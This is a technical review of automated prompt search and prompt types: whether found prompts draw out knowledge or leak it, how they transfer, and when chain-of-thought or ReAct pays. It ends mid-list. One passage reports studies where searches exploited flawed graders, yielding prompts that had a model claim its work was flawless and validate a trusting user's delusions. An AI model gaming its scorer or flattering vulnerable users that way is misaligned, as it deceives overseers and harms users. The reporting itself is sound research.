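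GEPA uses most of its scored answers to compare prompts rather than to learn from failures. In the DeepSeek search on MATH-500, the model answered 100 validation questions with the starting prompt and with each of three new ones, which accounts for 400 of the 445 scored answers. The search took a little over six hours on a laptop, and the other searches in that study took 10 to 13 hours. Zhou and Cheng ran 20 rounds of GEPA on data-center GPUs, which took from 45 minutes to about seven and a half hours, depending on the model and the task.

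To reduce the amount of testing, Zhou and Cheng built a pool of 100 prompts by adding each new prompt that beat the old one on just three questions. They often rewrote several prompts at once, and then ran only 20 of the 100 on the full validation set. One version of this method beat the starting prompt in all ten comparisons. Picking the 20 at random worked about as well as using a small neural network to predict which prompts were promising.

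A search also needs a model to write the prompts. DSPy recommends a strong one for GEPA and gives GPT-5 as an example, while Giummarra and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8. The prompt-writing model is called far less often than the model being tested, so it can cost more per call without making up most of the total cost.

DSPy recommends at least 300 example questions, though 30 can already be useful. It suggests using 20% of them for training and 80% for validation, roughly the reverse of the usual split for training neural networks. A few failures are often enough to suggest a better instruction, but checking that it is better takes many questions. At 70% accuracy, a score has a standard error of 8.4 points with 30 questions and 2.6 points with 300. The final test requires additional held-out questions.

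Using the finished prompt also takes compute, because the model has to read it with every question. GEPA's prompt for Qwen on MATH-500 raised the average input from about 163 tokens to 1,414. Responses became shorter and arrived about 30% sooner, but total tokens per question still rose by 63%. MIPROv2's prompts can be even longer because they include exemplars. In tests by Agrawal and colleagues, they were up to 9.2 times as long as GEPA's.

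## Whether a found prompt draws out knowledge or supplies it

When a search finds a prompt that raises a model's score, the new wording may bring out facts that the old one missed. It may also carry information from the example questions used in the search, such as which answer is most common. In early tests on factual recall, much of the gain came from this added information. The source of the gain matters to anyone who wants to measure a model's knowledge or use the prompt on questions whose answers nobody can check, though it may not matter to someone who only wants right answers to questions like the examples.

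### A score as a lower bound

A model that gets a question wrong may still have the fact in its weights. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, made this argument about BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks in a text. Suppose BERT learned where Barack Obama was born from a sentence that starts "The birth place of Barack Obama is". The prompt "Barack Obama was born in ___" may then fail to bring out the fact. If A(t) is the model's accuracy with prompt t, and K is the share of the facts that it knows, then

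A(t) ≤ K for every prompt t

Each score is therefore a lower bound on K, and a prompt with a higher score gives a tighter bound.

The test set, LAMA, covers 41 relations, such as place of birth, with up to 1,000 facts for each. An answer counted as correct if BERT gave the right word the highest probability.

Jiang and colleagues created new prompts by turning Wikipedia sentences that contained both the subject and the object of a known fact into templates, and by translating existing prompts into German and back to get paraphrases. They then scored the candidates for each relation on facts that did not appear in LAMA. In one example, BERT completed "DirectX is developed by ___" with "Intel", but correctly completed "___ released the DirectX" with "Microsoft".

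The hand-written prompts scored 31.1%. Using the best single prompt for each relation raised the score to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of several prompts raised it to 39.6%. The score would be 52.6% if a fact counted whenever at least one candidate prompt elicited it, but that figure is less useful as a bound because, like pass@k, it includes lucky guesses.

AutoPrompt, which Shin and colleagues introduced in 2020, searches for individual words instead of whole phrases. It places a few filler words between the subject and the blank, then replaces them one at a time, using the model's gradients to estimate how each change would affect the probability of the right answer. In a retest by Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, its prompts scored 42.2%. Many of them read as nonsense. For example, to find out what position a person held, AutoPrompt puts "explorers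 voting municipal → consecrated" between the name and the blank.

### Right answers without knowledge

The lower-bound argument assumes that every right answer comes from the model's knowledge. Zhong and colleagues showed that this assumption fails even when the search and the test use different facts.

They began with two simple programs without a language model. One learned the most common answer for each relation from AutoPrompt's training facts and always gave that answer, which was right for 17.3% of LAMA. The other also learned which words in a name go with which answers, and scored 24.6%. For instance, it learned that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

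Next they ran a prompt search on a BERT with random weights, which can't contain any facts. Their own method, OptiPrompt, searches for lists of numbers to feed into the model in place of words. It scored 48.6% on LAMA with the ordinary BERT. On a slightly smaller version of the test, it scored 50.8% with the ordinary BERT and 19.9% with the random one. Nearly all the random model's right answers were the most common answer for the relation being tested.

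AutoPrompt got nothing right with the random model, but that doesn't show that its prompts only draw out knowledge. With the ordinary BERT, its prompts for six relations produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time. The "consecrated" prompt produced "bishop" for every person in the test. A random network is harder to steer than a trained one, so this control can miss some of what a search has learned.

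Zhong and colleagues therefore divided the LAMA facts into predictable and unpredictable ones. They counted a fact as predictable if the name-matching program got it right, or if a BERT with random weights or random word representations did after training on the same training facts.

| Facts | Hand-written prompts | Jiang and colleagues, single prompt | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
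| Predictable | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| Other | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| All | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt's gain of 11 points over the hand-written prompts shrinks to 2.4 points on the facts that the training data didn't predict. OptiPrompt still gains 8.7 points on those facts, so search probably brought out some additional knowledge. Dividing the facts this way is an imperfect test of knowledge, since BERT may know many of the predictable facts, and some of the others may follow a subtler pattern.

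Total accuracy on a relation can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues found that changing "plays in ___ position" to "plays at ___ position" raised accuracy by 23.2 points. In the breakdown by Zhong and colleagues, accuracy on the predictable facts for this relation rose from 1.3% to 56.7%, and on the others from 0.0% to 0.2%. The predictable facts make up 41.7% of the total, the same share as the most common answer, "midfielder", so the new wording apparently just made BERT predict "midfielder" more often.

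AutoPrompt's prompt for native languages raised overall accuracy from 72.2% to 79.7% but lowered it from 64.4% to 48.9% on the facts that weren't predictable, so it drew out less of the knowledge stored in the model. Antarctica is the answer to 72% of the questions about continents, and both AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt led BERT to put Snowdon, a Welsh mountain, in Antarctica.

The 2019 results already gave reason for caution, because Jiang and colleagues' best single prompts did no better than hand-written ones when every distinct answer had equal weight. Both scored 22.8% on this average, which kept common answers from dominating. The best combination of prompts still did better, at 26.6%.

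### How to tell the two apart

Held-out questions expose a prompt that contains particular answers, but not one that exploits a pattern common to the search and test sets. If 60% of the people in both sets speak French, a prompt that always makes the model answer "French" scores 60% on each. A test set with a different mix of answers works better. If it had ten languages in equal numbers, the same prompt would score 10%.

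A randomly initialized model has no knowledge, so anything it gets right must come from the search. But this control requires access to the model's architecture, which users of an online service don't have. It is also useless for an ordinary written prompt, because an untrained network can't follow instructions.

The experimenter can also shuffle the facts, keeping all the names and answers but pairing them at random, then run the search on some of the shuffled pairs and test the result on the rest. Knowledge no longer helps, but the mix of answers stays the same, so always answering "French" still scores 60%. The search's score on shuffled facts roughly measures how much it can gain from the mix alone. Shuffling also destroys real patterns, such as the one between "football" and FIFA. To keep those patterns, Zhong and colleagues left the facts unchanged and gave BERT random representations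 of the words.

With prompts in plain English, one can also read the prompt and look for answers in it.

### Found prompts on new questions and new models

Newer search methods can also fit their examples too closely. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared GEPA, which rewrites prompts after reading failed answers, with a method that trains a model to write prompts. Both methods used the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics competition to find a prompt for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The test problems came from later AIME competitions and from HMMT, another mathematics competition.

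| Prompt | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT, Nov. 2025 | HMMT, Feb. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 47.0% | 54.4% | 40.7% | 27.9% |
| GEPA | 46.9% | 54.2% | 40.6% | 27.1% |
| p1, from two problems | 54.0% | 62.2% | 45.4% | 29.4% |

Surprisingly, p1 did best when it used only two of the 30 problems. The reason lies in how much prompts differ in their scores. Suppose there are N prompts, and the model answers one problem M times with each. If pₙ is the true success rate with prompt n and p̄ is the average of these rates, the expected variance of the measured scores is

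((N − 1) / N²) Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ) / M + (1/N) Σₙ (pₙ − p̄)²

The first term is noise from random responses, and the second is the real difference between prompts. Adding varied problems can shrink the second term. For example, if one prompt succeeds 80% of the time on one problem and 20% on another, and a second prompt does the reverse, both average 50% and the search has no basis for choosing between them. p1 therefore picks the problems on which the real differences are largest.

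The prompt from p1 asks for an unedited stream of thought, including doubts and dead ends. That instruction could apply to any hard problem. GEPA's prompt contains a passage on line segments of length 1 that run from the x-axis to the y-axis, with the equation for points on them, which would help with very few other problems. Gao and colleagues conclude that GEPA memorizes while p1 generalizes.

The methods' inputs probably explain much of this. GEPA's reflection model reads the training problems and can copy details from them. The prompt writer in p1 receives the same general request each time and learns only from the scores, so it has little chance to pass on facts about a specific problem. It can still overfit, as when training on one particular problem lowered the AIME 2025 score to 45.0%.

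The evidence for memorization comes from reading the prompts, since GEPA's scores hardly differ from the starting point. The figures for p1 are also the best of several runs, and a different pair of problems gave 50.1% on AIME 2025. GEPA did better than p1 on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. It raised the score from 35.0% to 39.1%, while p1 reached at most 37.4%. The same advice tends to help with most IFBench questions, so a larger set of examples is useful there.

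A found prompt may also suit only the model used in the search. Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, used a version of GEPA to find prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2, then tried them on three other models. With these prompts, DeepSeek's score rose from 91.7% to 100% on formal algebra proofs and from 88.9% to 94.4% on GPQA science questions. The prompts were rarely the best for the other models, and Pandey and colleagues conclude that the prompts depend on behaviour specific to DeepSeek.

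This is weak evidence of a failure to transfer. Every score is a multiple of 1/36, so each test probably had only 36 questions. If so, DeepSeek gained three right answers on one test and two on the other. GPT-5.4-mini gained four on algebra with the same prompt, more than DeepSeek did. None of the three other models scored lower with the final prompts than with the starting prompts.

A clearer case of transfer is a prompt that APE found before GPT-4 came out. It starts with "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and states the goal of getting the right answer. Hebenstreit, Praas and colleagues (2023) tested it on six models in *An automatically discovered chain-of-thought prompt generalizes to novel models and datasets*. For GPT-4, it was the best of the nine reasoning prompts and did better than sending only the question and its answer options.

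But it barely beat "Let's think step by step", which Kojima and colleagues had proposed without a search. On GPT-4, the 95% intervals for the two phrases overlap heavily (0.77 to 0.90 and 0.73 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement with the right answers). So the benefit that carried over probably came from reasoning in writing rather than from the particular words. The combinations of prompts that Jiang and colleagues found also lost little when used on another model. The larger BERT scored 42.2% with weights chosen for the smaller one, compared with 43.9% with weights chosen for itself.

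### When nobody knows the right answers

All these searches scored prompts against known correct answers. If nobody knows the answers, the score has to come from something else, such as a language model that grades each response without a reference answer. The search will then favor prompts whose responses the grader rates highly, whether or not those responses are true.

Researchers demonstrated this by running GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. In one, the model had to build a chain of words such as "rock", "roll" and "dice" (from "rock and roll" and "roll the dice") and then criticize its own work. The grader read this criticism and might reject a link if the model admitted a flaw, so the model scored best by insisting that everything was correct. Another task rewarded the model for supporting a user's delusions, but only if notes from past conversations showed that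 the user trusted AI uncritically. GEPA's prompt for this task explicitly told the model to check whether the user was a skeptic or a believer, then debunk the user's suspicion for a skeptic or validate it for a believer.

Most of the GEPA prompts that led to frequent exploitation stated the strategy in plain English. The strategy appeared less consistently in the reasoning traces of models trained on the same tasks by reinforcement learning. Deleting the exploitative instructions from the prompts lowered the flawed score and generally improved performance on the real task.

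Reading a found prompt before using it is therefore worth the few minutes it takes, but it won't reveal every problem. An instruction to use jargon such as "quantum" and "surveillance" looks stylistic, yet it tended to make the model validate delusions. Reading can also miss a trick that the model already uses without prompting, because the prompt may not mention it.

In some fields, a program can check an answer that nobody knew in advance. The proof checker Lean, which Pandey and colleagues used for their algebra problems, accepts a proof only if every step is valid. A search can safely use Lean's result as its score, provided the formal statement matches the intended question. Most factual questions cannot be checked this way.

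#### Agreement between samples

Another possible score is how often a model's answers agree with each other. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, used this score to search for words to begin a base model's response. Base models are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants.

The search first listed the 20 two-token openings that the model was most likely to write itself. For each opening, the model then completed 16 responses to each of 30 mathematics problems. If p(a) is the share of responses that gave answer a, the disagreement on a problem is the entropy

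H = −Σₐ p(a) log₂ p(a)

If all 16 answers are the same, H is 0. If they split 12 to 4, H is 0.81 bits, and if they split 8, 4 and 4, it is 1.5 bits. The search discarded openings that often led to no answer, then selected the one with the lowest average H.

For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening was a period, a blank line and the word "Okay". It raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained by reinforcement learning. The best of 500 openings tested against the right answers was only 1.1 points better than the one chosen without those answers. For Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

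In this case the search almost certainly drew out an ability that the model already had. A choice among 20 openings can carry at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, far too few to encode the solutions to 500 problems. The problems also have many different answers, so the search could not exploit a common one.

Wang and colleagues traced the effect to one stage of Olmo's training, in which 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces began with "Okay". They ran a shortened version of that stage with every "okay" replaced by "chicken". Accuracy with an opening that ended in "Chicken" was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% without the replacement. The word evidently works as a signal to start reasoning, regardless of its meaning.

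Agreement among a model's answers is a much riskier score for factual questions. AutoPrompt's "bishop" prompt would get a perfect score, since the model gives the same answer every time. A model can also be consistently wrong because it learned a common misconception. Wang and colleagues tested their method on mathematics and programming, where right answers tend to match and wrong ones tend to differ. Zhao and colleagues found that taking the majority answer to factual questions changed accuracy little for most models.

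#### Questions that time will answer

Forecasting offers a score that no grader can distort. The experimenter collects questions about future events, records the model's answers under each prompt, and waits for the outcomes. If the model gives probabilities, a common measure is the Brier score, for which lower is better. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

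The objection that Zhong and colleagues raised applies here too. Suppose that only 20% of the events in a set happen. A model that always states a probability of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, and one that always states 20% gets

0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16

A search could achieve this large improvement with one sentence, "Most of these events do not happen", which adds no information about any particular event. A fair test compares the found prompt with a constant forecast at the base rate, and uses later questions, for which the share of events that happen may differ.

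Waiting for outcomes also slows the search for a prompt. Events in the same period often depend on one another, so 200 questions about one election provide much less evidence than 200 unrelated ones. Past events are a quicker substitute if they happened after the model's training ended and the model can't look them up. But a prompt that works for forecasts may not work for questions that later events can't settle, such as what caused a historical event.

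### Facts that a model never states

A prompt search can't find the right answer if none of the prompts it tries produces it, even if the search scores prompts perfectly. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that models encode but don't state. They gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on four relations, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question.

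To detect hidden knowledge, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether a given answer is right. They then measured knowledge of a fact as

K = (pairs in which the right answer ranks above the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Pairing each of the two acceptable answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked the acceptable answer higher in three pairs, and the probe did so in all eight. In 1,000 attempts, the model sometimes wrote "Volvo" but never the reference answer, "Volvo Buses".

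On average, the probe's measure of knowledge was 40% higher than the best measure based on the model's output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Also requiring the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1% reduced the share to 7.2%.

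Such answers are very hard to reach by sampling. If the chance of a right answer were 0.3% per attempt, 1,000 attempts would miss it only about 5% of the time, so the real chance is probably lower. Even a prompt that made the answer ten times as likely would then produce it in fewer than 3% of attempts. The most common of the 1,000 answers was right for 22.0% of the questions, only slightly more than the 21.2% for a single answer made of the most probable tokens. The answer that the probe ranked highest was right for 23.7%, and this would have risen to 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

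Gekhman and colleagues tried only one wording of each question, so they did not rule out that another prompt would work. Written reasoning might also recover some of these facts, as it did for the larger models that Calderon and colleagues tested. The probe, like a found prompt, may supply some of the knowledge it seems to draw out, because it was trained on about 2,000 other questions and may partly detect what right answers tend to look like. The researchers kept the test facts out of its training, but as with LAMA, the training and test facts could still share patterns.

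#### Models trained to withhold facts

Developers train some models not to state certain facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tested Chinese models on 90 questions about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often made false claims but sometimes answered correctly, which shows that they had at least some of the facts. A grader model compared each response with a list of facts from an uncensored model and scored its accuracy and completeness from 0 to 100.

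Asking for honesty helped somewhat. The best such prompt for Qwen3-32B started "Be completely honest" and told the model never to withhold facts. It raised the average score from 42.8 to 52.3, but the share of responses with at least one false claim hardly changed, from 36.6% to 35.2%. For a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the best honesty prompt raised the score only from 17.2 to 19.8.

Exemplars worked better than instructions. The researchers put 16 unrelated questions in the prompt, with correct answers the model itself had written. This raised Qwen3-32B's score to 66.1 and lowered the share of responses with false claims to 20.7%. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 15.3 to 76.9. The exemplars contained nothing about the censored topics, so the additional facts must have come from the model's weights. Even ordinary chat exchanges in the prompt made the responses more honest, which suggests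 that a long context weakens the effect of the censorship training. None of the methods removed all the false claims.

Casademunt and colleagues could measure this only because an uncensored model supplied the facts. They also tested a check that needs no outside facts, asking the censored model to judge its own response as if another model had written it. Averaged over true and false responses, Qwen3-32B's verdicts were right 86.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A prompt search could use these verdicts as its score when nobody knows the answers. But the researchers tested the check only on ordinary responses, and a search would favor any false response that passed it.

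## Choosing between the three kinds of prompt

On a model that doesn't reason unless told to, switching from a static prompt to chain-of-thought can raise accuracy much more than rewording the static prompt. ReAct often costs several times as much as chain-of-thought, and is worth the extra cost mainly when the model lacks something it needs, such as a patient's record, a recent fact or the result of a long calculation. Several 2026 studies compared these kinds of prompt directly, but few of the comparisons were entirely fair.

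### Checking claims against tables

The closest direct test is *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2026). The model had to decide whether a table supported or refuted a claim. On three of the four test sets, "not enough info" could also be the right answer. The tables came from Wikipedia, health websites and scientific papers.

Every prompt started from the same one-sentence instruction to verify the claim against the table, with no examples. With ReAct, the model could also query the table in SQL, a language for searching tables and calculating with them. The researchers then ran three search methods from the DSPy library on each kind of prompt, using the same 100 training claims: MIPROv2, SIMBA and COPRO. COPRO proposes new instructions based on the scores of earlier ones. All three methods could change only the instructions.

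The table gives mean accuracy over the four test sets, calculated from the paper's results. The first figure in each cell is for the starting prompt, and the second is for the best of the three search methods.

| Model | Static | Chain-of-thought | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% → 61.9% | 76.9% → 78.7% | 78.6% → 77.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.4% → 69.1% | 81.4% → 82.8% | 80.8% → 82.2% |
| Gemma3-12B | 62.1% → 66.4% | 74.2% → 77.6% | 69.5% → 76.8% |
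| Gemma3-27B | 65.4% → 69.1% | 77.8% → 80.2% | 75.0% → 80.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.7% → 71.0% | 79.1% → 80.0% | 78.0% → 80.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% → 78.7% | 83.1% → 84.7% | 83.0% → 84.0% |

For Qwen3-32B, written reasoning added 14 points to the static prompt's score, while search added less than 2 points to any of the three prompts. Those search gains are slightly overstated because the scores after search come from the best of three methods, chosen by test score. For all six models, the chain-of-thought prompt beat the best static prompt before any search.

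Wording mattered even less. The researchers tried Qwen3-32B's chain-of-thought prompt with a paraphrased instruction, a much longer one and none at all, and mean accuracy stayed between 80.9% and 81.7%.

Search helped ReAct more, at least for the Gemma models, which gained 7.3 and 5.6 points. Before search, ReAct scored up to 4.7 points below chain-of-thought. Afterward, the two were within about a point of each other for every model, so a comparison that uses an untuned prompt can underrate ReAct. But all three search methods lowered Qwen3-8B's ReAct score, and COPRO lowered Gemma3-27B's from 75.0% to 68.8%.

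On the Wikipedia tables, Qwen3-32B accepted 90% of the true claims with the starting static prompt, but also 56% of the false ones. With SIMBA's prompt, it accepted only 30% of the false claims, but also fewer of the true ones (68%). With chain-of-thought and no search, it accepted 85% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. Reasoning made the model better at telling true claims from false ones, whereas search mostly made it refute more of both.

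SIMBA improved ReAct partly by making it more like chain-of-thought. On claims from scientific papers, Qwen3-32B originally used the SQL tool 90% of the time, but only 42% of its tool use succeeded. SIMBA's prompt told it to answer immediately if the table already contained the information it needed. Tool use fell to 35%, the written reasoning grew by a third, and accuracy rose from 61.5% to 66.2%. Chain-of-thought had scored 66.4% on the same claims before any prompt optimization.

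The researchers also read 50 of these claims closely. Chain-of-thought sometimes treated a lower error rate as a worse result, while ReAct did better on claims that required several checks. With the 8-billion-parameter model, every claim that only chain-of-thought got right involved a failed tool call. In this sample, Qwen3-32B was right more often with ReAct (78%) than with chain-of-thought (70%), but on all 429 claims it was right less often with ReAct (61.5%) than with chain-of-thought (68.8%), so 50 claims are too few to choose a prompt.

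The tables were in the prompt, so the study didn't test recall, and ReAct had nothing to look up. The results don't show how the three kinds of prompt would compare if the model had to find the table first. GPT-4o, the strongest of the six models, gained only about 5 points from chain-of-thought. A model that reasons without being told to would probably gain even less.

### Nineteen tasks and what they cost

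*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared three approaches using DeepSeek-V3.1 on 19 tasks in areas such as finance, medicine and planning. The first was a hand-coded workflow that called tools in a fixed order. The second was ReAct, in which the model had the same tools but chose the order itself. The third was a single call to the model with ReAct's default prompt and no tools. Many of the tools were themselves calls to the model with only part of the problem, so ReAct often used them to divide up the reasoning rather than to look anything up.

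The researchers also wrote and tuned a single prompt by hand for each task. These are some of the scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Task | Workflow | ReAct | Single call, default prompt | Single call, tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (calculations from financial reports) | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| MedAgentBench (work with patient records) | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Working out dates | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
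| Questions about a small table of penguins | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| US income tax | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Average of all 19 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

The workflow cost an average of $0.70 per 100 questions, compared with $1.66 for ReAct and $0.44 for the single call with the default prompt. On FinQA, ReAct cost almost seven times as much as the single call and was right about half as often. Kumar and colleagues report that ReAct's tool calls often failed because the model wrote them incorrectly.

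The tuned prompts matched ReAct's average at less than a third of the cost. Much of their advantage over the default prompt came from instructions that set out a procedure, which made the tuned prompts more like chain-of-thought prompts than static ones. On medical formulas, for example, prompts with such instructions scored 0.86, compared with 0.33 for prompts without them. When the researchers ruled out these instructions, the overall average fell to 0.50.

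The averages also obscure a sharp difference between two tasks and the other 17. MedAgentBench requires the model to read and update patient records, and a customer service task requires it to look up and change orders. Rewording a prompt cannot make up for a lack of access to those records. On those 17 other tasks, the workflow averaged 0.63, the tuned single prompt 0.62 and ReAct 0.55.

ReAct's low scores were partly due to its tools, which the researchers had designed for the fixed workflows. In a further test on eight tasks, they replaced these with tools that a program had derived from records of earlier runs. ReAct's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.54, but its cost rose from $1.15 to $11.17 per 100 questions.

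### Manuals with thousands of rules

One might expect ReAct to do well when the rules fill a long manual and each step determines what to look up next. In *Tasks over Application Manuals*, Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on two such jobs. One was to assign diagnosis codes to 1,000 hospital discharge summaries, using manuals of more than 3,000 pages. The other was to calculate the offense level, a number that guides sentencing, for 200 US federal cases.

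In one case, the defendant had committed bank fraud and conspired to produce and sell marijuana. The rules set the fraud at level 30 and the drug offense at level 29, combined them into level 32, then subtracted 3 levels for accepting responsibility. The calculation had to exclude a third charge, identity theft.

The researchers tried four ways of giving GPT-5 the manual. In the first, it received passages from a single search. In the second, it could request more searches, and in the third, it browsed the manual with ReAct. In the fourth, a series of specialized agents used the same browsing tools as ReAct.

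| Method | Sentencing, exactly right | Sentencing, average error | All diagnosis codes right | Main diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 7.5% | 2.87 levels | 1% | 42.7% |
| Repeated searches | 11% | 2.80 levels | 1% | 45.7% |
| ReAct | 15.5% | 3.04 levels | 1% | 20% |
| Specialized agents | 14.5% | 2.34 levels | 0.7% | 50.1% |

ReAct got the most sentencing cases exactly right, about twice as many as a single search, but it also had the largest average error. On diagnosis codes, it was by far the worst at identifying the main diagnosis. A content filter stopped the specialized agents in 35 of the 200 sentencing cases, and they might have done better without it. If the overall score counts those 35 cases as failures, the agents were right in 17.6% of the cases they finished.

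The scores for complete sets of codes are so low partly because a typical patient has about 12 codes, and a single wrong code makes the whole set incorrect.

Soni and colleagues also examined 50 failed ReAct runs. In 38 of them, the steps were inconsistent with the case or with each other, often because the model had chosen the wrong section of the manual early and reasoned sensibly from there. Seven runs stopped too soon, and five missed a required step. Checking the first choice of section against the facts of the case before the model continues might prevent more of these errors than better access to the text, which wouldn't fix most of them.

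### Calculating and planning

Tools help much more when they perform a calculation that the model can't do in writing. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) presents 200 four-option questions whose answers come from PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water.

| Model | Static | Chain-of-thought | With the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 38.0% | 83.5% |
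| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 43.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 35.0% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 34.5% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 35.0% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 38.5% | 40.5% | 23.5% |

Chain-of-thought made Sonnet write 140 times as much and raised its score by 6 points, which is within the margin of error. Adding the simulator raised the score by another 41 points. Gemini did worse with the simulator because it often used up its 24 steps navigating the long output files. When the program pasted the output directly into the prompt, Gemini scored 47%.

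Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the models got some questions wrong with the tool that they had answered correctly without it. Opus, for example, answered 84 questions correctly without the simulator and got 14 of those (16.7%) wrong with it. This is almost the same as its error rate with the simulator on all 200 questions (16.5%), as one would expect if most of its right answers without the tool were lucky guesses. These errors are therefore weak evidence that the tool did harm.

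Tools helped much less with planning. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 50 planning tasks and used a program to check every action. Models that wrote a complete plan in advance solved up to 78% of the solvable tasks, while agents that acted one step at a time, including ReAct, solved at most 40%.

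The setup didn't force the agents to do worse, because they could have read the task, written a complete plan and then carried it out. Most of their failures came from attempting an action the rules didn't allow, which ended the task. They rarely checked the current situation before acting. Chain-of-thought raised success by up to 20 points for three of the four models, though no gain was significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. More elaborate prompts used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as the static prompt, with no clear benefit.

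### What a fair comparison holds equal

To show that one kind of prompt is better than another, an experiment should hold four things equal: the information available to the model, the computation, the answer format and the effort spent on each prompt.

A single call scored zero on MedAgentBench because it had no access to the patient records the tasks require. That score shows the value of access, not of the ReAct loop. To test the loop itself, an experimenter could compare it with a static prompt that includes the results of a fixed search. The manuals study does something close to this with its single search, but it has no condition without the manual, so it can't show how much the manual helped.

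**Computation.** A ReAct run in the 19-task study cost nearly four times as much as a single call, so a fair comparison would be with a vote among about four single answers. Results from such comparisons are mixed. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found that, for the same budget, repeated independent attempts beat an agent at competitive programming, where tests can pick out a correct attempt. In *SupChain-Bench* (2026), however, one ReAct run of at most ten steps beat a simpler method on nearly all models, even though the simpler method had five tries and needed only one to be right.

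Two methods with the same budget by one measure may have different budgets by another. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a single agent with a team of three, giving each about the same number of model calls for prompt search. The team needed three calls for each step, so it completed 64 practice runs while the single agent completed 132.

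**Answer format.** The prompts should allow the same answers, and the scoring should extract answers equally well from each prompt's output. The table-checking study has a small flaw because models sometimes answered "not enough info" on the Wikipedia tables, where that is never correct. Qwen3-32B did so on 4% of claims with the static prompt and 5% with chain-of-thought, so this can't explain the gap between the two prompts.

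**Effort.** In the 19-task study, tuning a single prompt by hand raised its average by 9 points, as much as ReAct's lead over the default prompt. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) wrote its single-call prompt to mirror the agent's goals and checklist, then listed what was and wasn't equal between the two. The baseline needs to be chosen with the same care. In *Strategist* (2026), Lu, Xu and colleagues ran 18 methods with six model settings each, picked the best of the 108 combinations on training questions, and only then scored it on the test.

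The three main studies meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Study | Information | Computation | Answer format | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table checking | Equal | More for ReAct | Equal | Same starting instruction and search methods |
| 19 tasks | No tools for single calls | Unequal, but costs reported | Extra call to extract some answers from tuned prompts | Six weeks of work on the tasks, but default prompts for ReAct and the basic single call |
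| Manuals | Same manuals, different access | Unequal | Equal | Short prompts for searches, detailed procedure for ReAct |

The table-checking study is the fairest comparison. Its main flaw favors ReAct, but ReAct still didn't clearly beat chain-of-thought. The 19-task study is good evidence that a carefully built workflow can beat an ordinary ReAct agent, but weaker evidence about how well a carefully tuned one would do.

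### A decision procedure

Three questions are usually enough to choose a prompt to start with.

**1. Is the fact in the prompt, in the model or only outside it?**

If the prompt contains the information needed to answer, the model doesn't need to search. A static prompt is a reasonable first choice for finding one detail in a text, such as the notice period in a contract. If the answer depends on comparing several details, chain-of-thought is a better first choice, as the table-checking results show.

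If the model's weights probably contain the fact, brief reasoning is worth trying because it often helps recall, while longer reasoning adds little. To check whether the model can recall facts of this kind, one can ask it questions with known answers, several times each, with search turned off.

If the answer depends on a fact the model doesn't know, the model needs a search tool or a document. When one search per question is enough, a program can run the search and paste the results into the prompt. ReAct, or a model trained to search, is the better choice when the second search depends on the results of the first.

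**2. Does the answer need calculation?**

For a few steps of arithmetic or logic, the model should reason in writing or use its built-in reasoning. For a long or very precise calculation, it needs a tool such as a code interpreter or a simulator. If the steps are always the same, a fixed workflow is likely to be cheaper to run than ReAct and may be more accurate.

**3. What does a wrong answer cost compared with a declined one?**

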